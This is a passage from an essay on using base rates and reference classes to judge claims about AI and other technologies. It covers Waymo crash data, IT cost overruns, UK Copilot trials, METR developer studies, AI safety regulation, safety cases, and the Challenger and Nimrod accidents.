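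The comparison depends heavily on location. Waymo's rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86 across the five areas, while the human rate runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so most of the difference between a 65% and a 90% reduction comes from the human rate. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual, so Waymo's reweighting of the human rates accounts for location but not time of day.

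Reporting rules also differ between driverless and human-driven cars. American operators of driverless cars must report even minor crashes, while crashes by human drivers usually enter the data only if the police file a report. Waymo corrects for this using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes nationwide go unreported, which may not hold in every city. But the result doesn't depend on this correction, because crashes in which an airbag deployed show the same 82% reduction without it.

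The unit of counting can also mislead. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the rate of crashes per mile is much lower than the rate of crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. An analyst who mistakenly compared Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would cut the 82% reduction to roughly 68%.

The choice of drivers is the most open to argument. Waymo includes everyone on the local roads, even people who are drunk or looking at a phone, to measure the change from current conditions. A critic might prefer a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, arguing that a machine should meet the standard we expect of a careful person. Waymo has compared its cars with such a driver when assessing collision avoidance, but nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate to use. If leaving out careless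 drivers removed half of the human crashes and none of the miles, Waymo's reduction in crashes relative to human drivers would be 64%. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers may be the closest match for the people robotaxis replace, but they have no public crash rate either.

The age of the car matters little. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo keeps a large advantage in injury crashes on city streets under all of these reasonable comparisons. That makes the finding much stronger than the 82% figure alone would, because a regulator can accept it without deciding which human drivers are the right comparison.

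There is much less evidence for conditions unlike those in which Waymo collected its data. The five areas get almost no snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*), and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

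No one could have foreseen this from the 82% figure, because the data stopped in June and covered other roads. More importantly, Waymo says no collision or injury resulted, so the event would not have been counted even if it had happened on a city street. To judge whether Waymo's cars enter closed roads unusually often, a regulator would need to know how often human drivers do, which crash records don't show. Several cars running the same software may also make the same mistake together, which a rate per mile doesn't reveal.

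### Reference class tennis

Advocates who disagree about AI often answer each other's reference classes with new ones, which people who follow forecasting call reference class tennis. *Multitudinous outside views* guesses at how two well-known opponents would play it. The economist Robin Hanson might compare AI with other technologies that people called game-changing before they had attracted much investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, might compare it with the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent pace of computers. The essay adds that a dozen AI researchers would produce at least another dozen classes.

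More data on either class would not end this argument, because choosing a class already assumes a theory of what AI is. The record of earlier products is informative if AI is mainly a product that investors may overrate, but irrelevant if it is mainly a growing intelligence. The two sides would do better to argue about these theories directly, and to use their chosen classes to make predictions that can be checked soon. A forecast of next year's recall rate for medical devices is easy to check, unlike a forecast of harm that has never occurred.

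*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) supports the outside view but concedes that choosing a class "involves both art and science". A rule can still remove much of the discretion. It can take the choice away from the claimant, fix the outcome and the unit in advance, set a minimum number of cases, and require the full list of cases so that nobody omits the failures. It can also require a second class and an explanation of any large difference between the two results. Officials should settle these points before they see the base rates, because anyone who has seen them will be tempted to prefer the class that gives the convenient answer.

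A rule about which comparison class to use cannot make the classes' failure rates agree. The regulator in the nurses' example could adopt a consistent policy of using AI medical devices as the class, but the system's real chance of failure might still be nearer 50% than 8%. To find out, the regulator would need outcomes for language-model systems that sort emergency patients, and those outcomes will exist only after some hospitals have used such systems.

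## Base rates for AI's promised benefits in public spending

A ministry deciding whether to buy an AI system can already consult two comparison classes. Thousands of earlier IT projects show how far costs run past estimates, and there are a handful of earlier claims about savings from AI that somebody later checked. The savings claims matter more for most AI purchases, because suppliers sell these systems on what they will save.

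### How far IT projects overrun

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares the estimated and final costs of 4,677 projects that companies and American federal agencies finished between 2002 and 2014. The average overrun was 80%, and in the public sector it was 110%. Yet the median was zero, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it.

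A few extreme overruns account for the difference. The worst was on a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That one project, out of 4,677, adds six percentage points to the average.

The overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. Take only the projects that at least doubled their estimate. The fitted curve implies that the share of them costing more than *x* times the estimate is:

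(x / 2)^(−1.3)

About one in eight would cost more than ten times the estimate, and one in twenty more than twenty times. Beyond ten times, the real projects did even worse than the curve predicted.

With a tail like that, the average depends on which disasters a sample happens to include, and larger samples tend to include larger ones. An earlier sample of 1,471 projects, described in SCL's *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts* (2017), had an average overrun of 27%, although one project in six overran by 200%. The other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average. The British transport department's consultants got 42% from 5,303 projects, but they drop the most extreme cases, which probably explains part of the gap between 42% and 80%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the average IT overrun does not exist, because part of the fitted tail has no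 finite mean. Any actual list of projects has an average, but a ministry should not expect its own projects to settle around it.

The buyer of a single system should ask instead whether the budget could cover a cost several times the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme overruns happen when a fault in one component spreads to every component that depends on it. Their computer simulation of 300 linked components produced a similar tail, but they did not test the explanation on real projects. If that explanation is right, an AI assistant that has to read every mailbox and case file in a department is a riskier purchase than a transcription tool that works on its own.

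The record probably makes projects look more successful than they were, because only 29 of the 367 companies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached agreed to share data, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects.

*PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig, 2025) presents draft data on public IT projects in Denmark and Norway that show what an average can hide in a small class. Denmark introduced a compulsory model for state IT projects in 2011. "Large" projects here are those above about 200 million Danish kroner.

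| | Projects | Average overrun | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, large, outside the model | 8 | 110% | 84% | 313% |
| Denmark, large, under the model | 6 | 80% | 26% | 402% |
| Denmark, smaller, under the model | 62 | 12% | 2% | 178% |
| Norway, large | 13 | 2% | −3% | 84% |

One project accounted for most of the 80%. The other five large Danish projects under the model averaged an overrun of about 16%. Six projects are too few to show whether the model worked.

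Norway's 2% figure is the first direct evidence here that its system of outside reviewers is associated with accurate budgets. But it covers only 13 projects, which finished 29 months late on average. Denmark did better than Norway on roads and railways, so any Norwegian advantage seems limited to IT.

An AI contract worth £20 million, or roughly 175 million kroner, would fall between the largest of the 62 smaller Danish projects and the smallest of the 14 large ones, so an official could use the same table to justify an uplift of either 12% or 80%.

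### Three British trials of one assistant

Britain has unusually good evidence on claimed AI savings because several government departments tried Microsoft 365 Copilot at about the same time and published what they found.

The biggest trial gave the assistant to 20,000 officials for the last three months of 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from a survey question with ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts assigned each response the midpoint of its range, or 60 minutes for the top range, and averaged the results. The survey had 7,115 responses, about 36% of the people with licences. People who found the tool useless had less reason to respond. If everyone who didn't respond had saved nothing, the average would have been nine minutes,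 though that assumption is surely too pessimistic.

The Government Digital Service warned that the time savings were self-reported and that readers should consult other research on what such numbers mean in practice. It also converted the savings into 13 days a year, which Microsoft repeated as nearly two weeks per person and called "a significant productivity boost when scaled across the public workforce".

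The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by also surveying 2,535 staff who had no licence. After adjusting for grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, its analysts estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This figure is better than 26 minutes, but it still relies on staff's own estimates of the time they saved, and nobody took measurements before the trial. Licences also went to volunteers and people their colleagues nominated, and the trial covered only head-office staff.

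The smallest study, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), was the most informative. In it, 300 licence holders kept diaries of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts then corrected the results by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the user threw away the output or did the task only because Copilot was there.

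| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After removing unused output | After also removing extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The average reported saving, weighted by how often people recorded each published task type, was about 63 minutes per task. The first correction cuts this by about a sixth, and both together cut it by 57%, to about 27 minutes. Most of the reduction comes from treating extra tasks as pure waste, which is harsh, since some of the additional slides and summaries must have been worth something. But neither correction changes users' guesses about how long the tasks would have taken without Copilot.

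To check those guesses, the department watched six users and five non-users do set tasks, and an analyst scored each output out of five without knowing which group had produced it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
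| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot helped a great deal with summaries but hurt data analysis, even though the diaries had recorded a saving there. Eleven people are far too few to rely on, as the department acknowledged, and differences in skill could explain some of the gaps. Still, the results cast doubt on the diaries in a way that a larger survey could not have.

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, so this is only weak evidence that productivity did not rise. Some interviewees spent the saved time on more valuable work, while others took a training course or a lunchtime walk. These uses may be worthwhile, but they do not reduce a ministry's spending.

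### Expected and measured speed among developers

Software development offers a cleaner test, because researchers can randomly decide which tasks people may use AI for. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial in early 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average and who supplied 246 real tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI, then compared completion times.

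Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists forecast a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, according to an earlier abstract of the paper quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

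The last figure is the most relevant to public spending. These people had just done the work, knew their own projects well and had no product to sell, yet their estimate was off by 39 percentage points. Government pilot projects usually end by asking participants for the same kind of estimate.

Larger surveys of how much time people think AI saves them also call for caution. Respondents have to estimate how their week would have gone without AI, and to remember the failed attempts and the checking as clearly as the successes. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't correct errors that respondents share.

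METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a survey it published in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group surveyed. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, this is a small example of people adjusting a forecast once they know the record.

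### What auditors have found

The British government's headline figure for savings from digital technology and AI is £45 billion a year. It has no timetable, and the chair of the Commons science and technology committee complained that it rested partly on "extrapolations and assumptions", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. Explaining why the Treasury's 2025 Spending Review left the figure out, the minister Darren Jones called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*, 2025). In May 2026 another minister described it as "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving" (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*, 2026).

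That is a candid description, and it means that nobody can later say the forecast was wrong. Without a date or a commitment, the number can't be added to a track record, yet people still cite it as something to plan around. In July 2026, Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*, described a National Audit Office report as calling for better planning to secure the £45 billion. The National Audit Office itself argued that departments have to plan how AI will change staffing levels, roles and skills to achieve the efficiency benefits they expect.

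Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has been more sceptical. In March 2026 its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wrote to the civil service's chief operating officer to ask how the government had arrived at the "curiously specific" 26 minutes. He also asked how the saved minutes would benefit the public, and whether those benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and security (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). These are the right questions, and the departments' trials do not answer them. The Department for Business and Trade, for example, left value for money to a separate assessment.

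Departments may also be unable to check afterwards whether AI saved money. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) found that their cost information is used to control overall spending and gives little detail about individual services. A department that does not know what it costs to process an application cannot show that AI has reduced that cost.

American agencies have a similar gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026) reports that none of the four was systematically collecting lessons from these purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change this. GAO's recommendation concerns lessons such as contract terms and testing requirements, so carrying it out would not necessarily produce the list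 of promised and delivered savings that a base-rate requirement needs. Adding that list would take little extra work while agencies are already changing their policies.

### A £20 million contract with £60 million of savings

Suppose a department wants to spend £20 million on an AI system, and the supplier says it will save staff time worth £60 million over the life of the contract, with both figures in present values. The benefit-cost ratio is 60 / 20, or 3.0, which looks excellent.

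The Treasury's generic table gives uplifts for equipment and development from 10% to 200%, so the cost could be anywhere from £22 million to £60 million. The transport department's 42% uplift for IT gives £28.4 million. There is no official percentage for benefits, so the example uses figures from the Copilot diaries. Removing only unused output cuts the benefits by a sixth, to £50 million. Removing extra tasks as well cuts them by 57% in total, to £26 million.

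| Cost | £60m savings, as claimed | £50m savings | £26m savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20m, as claimed | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| £22m (10% uplift) | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| £28.4m (42% uplift) | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| £60m (200% uplift) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With the full cut to benefits, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.2 under the low uplift, so the proposal is just worth doing. Under the high uplift it falls to 0.4, which would make the proposal a serious waste of money.

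The 200% row probably deserves little weight, given the later IT data. It makes no sense for a fixed-price subscription to finished software, where most of the cost risk lies in training, integration and cleaning up old records. The choice of benefit figure is harder to dismiss. At a cost of £22 million, the project breaks even if savings fall 63% short of the claim, and the diaries suggest a shortfall of up to 57%. As a rough check, the 19 minutes a day saved at the Department for Work and Pensions is 56% below the 43 minutes that NHS staff reported for the same product, though the two workforces do very different jobs.

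The calculation still treats every saved minute as money. If managers turned only half of the remaining time into extra output or lower staffing, the benefit would be £13 million and the ratio at the low uplift would be 0.6. No trial has measured the share of time that managers convert this way, so it is probably the hardest number in the appraisal to defend.

A single trial of office software is a poor reference class for a system that detects benefit fraud. The 57% is a placeholder until departments have compared promised and delivered savings on a few dozen contracts. But leaving the claim at £60 million amounts to a 0% adjustment, for which there is less evidence.

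### The American rule on advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, already requires private companies to have a reasonable basis for objective advertising claims, including those about AI, before making them. The rule covers claims that state a percentage, but not vague praise.

The FTC has applied this to several AI companies. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss, and that the developers had trained it mainly on academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from making accuracy claims without competent evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 under an order that became final in 2025. The FTC had alleged that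 the company never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The software company accessiBe paid $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards.

In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, which reviews American advertising on the industry's behalf, examined a claim much closer to those that ministries hear. Microsoft had stated that between 67% and 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive. The Division found that the study behind the claim showed only that users felt more productive, which did not properly support an objective claim, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. By the same reasoning, a supplier could advertise that officials in the British trials reported saving 26 minutes, but not that they actually saved that time.

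The duty is weaker than a base-rate requirement in that an advertiser has to show evidence about its own product (the inside view) but not how its earlier promises turned out. Workado could have met the FTC's standard with one good test. The FTC also usually acts after the advertisement has run, whereas a ministry wants to know before it signs. Even so, these cases show that it is practical to ask AI companies for evidence, because American advertisers must already have it.

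### Do fast-improving tools make the record useless?

Suppliers can reasonably reply that these shortfalls shouldn't count against current products, because today's tools are much better. The Copilot trials took place in late 2024 and early 2025, and METR's developers used models from the first half of 2025.

The reply is largely right about the tools' effect on speed. METR (2026) repeated its experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. For ten developers from the original study, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. A ministry that had relied on the first trial would have forecast a slowdown around the time AI was probably beginning to save developers time.

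METR thinks the new figures understate the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing people and tasks. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, it estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with METR's overall estimate of about 6%.

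A base rate for claims, though, measures the gap between the promise and the result, and promises grow as the tools improve. In early 2025 developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, but they lost 19%. By May 2026 the median answer in METR's survey was a threefold speedup, or a saving of 67%, against measured savings of 4% to 18% a few months earlier. The two groups differ, the tools had improved again by May, and METR regards its measurements as a lower bound, so the difference is not a reliable estimate of the gap. It still gives some reason to doubt that the gap closes by itself as the technology gets better.

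The record of IT projects supports the same conclusion. Computing changed enormously between 2002 and 2014, yet Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant trend in the size of cost overruns (p = 0.737). Benefits may not follow the same pattern, however. A base rate also becomes less useful as the conditions behind it change, so a sensible appraisal would give the latest trials the most weight and reconsider the reduction applied to claimed benefits each time the contract is renewed. A supplier who says a new version has closed the gap between promised and actual benefits can then show this with results from the first few thousand users.

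Measuring this is getting harder, because people who like the tools no longer want to work without them, even for pay. Governments can avoid the problem more easily than METR can. A department rolling out half a million licences cannot issue them all on the same day, so it can choose at random which teams go first and compare their output with that of the teams still waiting, without taking the tools away from anyone. The Department for Business and Trade handed out about 30% of its licences at random, but only 18% of the diaries came from those users, so a future trial would do better to count finished work than to rely on self-reports.

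## Base rates in licensing and safety cases

A ministry that buys an AI assistant can check the supplier's claims a year later by counting the finished work. Regulators of the most capable models mostly have to judge claims about rarer and worse outcomes, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. Since 2025 the European Union and three American states have adopted rules on what developers must show about such risks. None of these rules requires a base rate, although one clause of the European text comes close.

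### What developers must now show

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the market. A company can meet those duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. The experts who led the drafting of its safety section, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

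The code lists historical incident data among eight example methods for gathering background information, but joins them with "and/or", so a company can leave it out. The company must then estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it can use a label such as "moderate", which nobody can check against how often the harm occurs.

The code's clause on safety margins comes close to requiring base-rate evidence. Signatories must leave room for errors in their own risk assessments, and one of the code's examples of what to consider is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is a base rate for safety claims. But the code doesn't specify who should keep this record or how much a poor record should widen the margin.

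Another clause could produce such a record. It requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The AI Office could compare these forecasts with what happened to learn how well each company predicts its own progress, though the code does not require it to.

The code also allows a comparison class of a single model. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and skip the independent evaluation the code otherwise expects, if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different route to harm. The earlier model can qualify by having been on the market before the code came out, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A period on the market without incident is better evidence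 of safety the longer it lasts and the more people use the model, but the code sets no minimum for either.

The American laws rely more on disclosure. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

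New York's RAISE Act, as amended by a bill printed in January (New York State Senate 2026), now closely follows California's law. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and was the first state to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

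| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Public body's yearly incident summary | None in the code | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |
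| Outside check | Evaluators before release, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of third parties | Developer describes its use of third parties | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Record of earlier claims | An example of what to consider | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including its own published framework, and assesses its internal controls. That is useful, but a company could follow its framework and still be wrong about the risk. If the framework relies on expert opinion, the auditor can confirm that the company consulted the experts, but the audit doesn't cover whether their earlier opinions proved right.

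The three state laws do contain a baseline. They exclude risks from information that people could already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't cite a rival's model as evidence that its own adds no risk.

All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A court could more easily decide whether a statement was reasonable if it knew how often similar statements had turned out to be wrong.

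### How a safety case argues

None of these rules requires a full safety case, but the EU report is similar to one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope is the system and the conditions the case covers, and the objectives define what "safe enough" means. The arguments are the reasons the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports each step. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

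Buhl and colleagues' example is an inability argument, in which a developer claims that a model cannot cause a catastrophe even if somebody tries to make it do so. The developer lists the ways the model could cause one, sets a capability limit for each, and tests whether the model stays below them all. It also leaves a buffer for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and writes a new safety case once the buffer runs out. Buhl and colleagues expected more capable systems to need different arguments, for example that safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm.

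Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether they prevent accidents, although most practitioners think they work.

A frequency can enter the argument in three places. Take the system that advises nurses on which emergency patients to treat first, again with invented numbers:

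- The rate of harm without the system helps to set the objective. If nurses working alone misjudge 5 patients in 10,000 badly enough to cause serious harm, the developer might have to show that the rate with the system is no higher.
- The rate in earlier deployments is evidence about this system. Three hospitals may have used it for a year and recorded 4 cases per 10,000 patients.
- The record of earlier safety claims is evidence about the argument. If 20 suppliers have claimed that their products were no worse than nurses, and 5 of those products turned out to be worse, the regulator should start with about a one-in-four chance that the claim is false.

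Developers already measure the first two for some products, as Waymo does. A base-rate requirement would add the record of earlier claims. It would suit inability arguments particularly well, because they depend on forecasts. A regulator could ask how often earlier models stayed within the buffer their developers had allowed.

### What a clean record can show

Developers often have a record with no serious harm in it. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much such a record proves. Suppose a system has handled *n* cases, each with the same independent chance *p* of a disaster. The chance of seeing no disasters at all is:

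(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that luck would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without a disaster, the risk could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. A developer needs about 30,000 cases without a disaster to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, and more if even one disaster occurs.

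| Disasters seen | Upper 95% bound | Cases needed to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

A large emergency department that treats 300 patients a day could test the nurses' system on 30,000 cases in 100 days. Getting independent cases is harder. If the system fails wherever a hospital stores its records in an unusual format, 30,000 patients at one hospital provide almost no evidence about the next hospital, and the number of trials for this kind of fault is the number of hospitals. Finding no such fault at 30 hospitals would show only that it affects fewer than about 10% of hospitals.

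The rule also assumes that someone would notice every disaster and that the system stays the same throughout. The second assumption fails for a language model that its developer updates every few months, because some of the record comes from a different version of the model.

A clean record cannot realistically show that a system's risk of catastrophe is low enough. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an objective that limits the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million per year. A clean record would have to cover 30 million years to support a claim of meeting that limit, or 30,000 years with a thousand identical systems. Any developer who gives such a figure is relying on an argument about how the system works. That argument may be good, but the absence of past catastrophes adds almost no support to it.

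### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing seven people. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked NASA staff how likely they thought the loss of a Shuttle was on a given flight. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose one.

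Past flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, provided a reference class. A range safety officer had examined nearly 2,900 of these flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

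A second Shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up in 2003, and NASA retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. We can compare this record with what each estimate implied. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so a failure rate of 1 in 50 per booster means about 1 in 25 per flight.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|
| Managers: 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineers: 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
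| Record of mature solid rockets: 1 in 25 | 5.4 |
| Actual result | 2 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was close. The estimate based on the rocket record was too pessimistic by a factor of about five, since only one of the 270 boosters NASA launched destroyed a Shuttle, while the managers' estimate was too optimistic by a factor of about 1,500. A 2011 NASA study put the risk on the early flights at around 1 in 10, so even the engineers had underestimated the risk of those flights.

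The clean record before *Challenger* could not have supported the managers' estimate of the risk. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 8 per flight. Engineers had also found that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the boosters on those flights, but because the seals had held, managers believed there was a margin of safety. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

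### The Nimrod

The Nimrod was a British military patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006 one, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct.

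BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The work was a chance to find this kind of hazard. Haddon-Cave found that it failed largely because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed it over, more than 40% of the hazards were still open and more than 30% were unclassified.

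The Nimrod's thirty years of flying was evidence, and a base-rate requirement would have made officials consider it. But they misjudged it in several ways. Engineers had added another hot-air duct around 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in the 1980s, and Haddon-Cave blamed both for the accident, along with a flaw in the original design. The aircraft's work had changed too, so some of the safe flights dated from when its plumbing was less dangerous and its schedule less demanding. The Royal Air Force had already lost three other Nimrods, one of them after an engine fire.

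Unlike the Shuttle managers, who ignored a relevant record, officials trusted the Nimrod's good record so much that they stopped examining the aircraft for faults. A rule that makes developers report a base rate could have the same effect if a good number leads reviewers to read the rest of the safety case less carefully. The risk is high for AI because developers change their models far more often than the air force changed its aircraft.

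### Multiplying a baseline by an AI effect

Where the AI system is new but the harm is old, analysts can start with the existing rate of harm and estimate how much AI changes it. The cybercrime model by Murray and colleagues works this way. An example with invented numbers has 200 criminal groups that each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause £500,000 of damage per success. The baseline is:

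200 × 50 × 0.02 × £500,000 = £100 million a year

Suppose experts then give these multipliers for a new model.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | × 1.0 | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per group | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | × 2.0 |
| Chance of success | × 1.1 | × 1.5 | × 2.0 |
| Combined effect | × 1.3 | × 2.7 | × 6.0 |
| Marginal risk per year | £32 million | £170 million | £500 million |

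No single estimate looks wildly uncertain, but the highest answer is about 16 times the lowest. The realistic range is somewhat narrower, because all three estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Most of the uncertainty comes from the AI effect, for which there is little past data, so a regulator should not trust such a model merely because it starts from a well-measured base rate.

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, estimated a baseline for biological risk and how AI would change it. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.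 It fell to 0.4% if there were also safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting models against misuse.

By these figures, AI multiplies the annual risk by five, adding 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Safeguards would remove more than 90% of the increase. These numbers are useful to a regulator because they show which policies the experts think matter.

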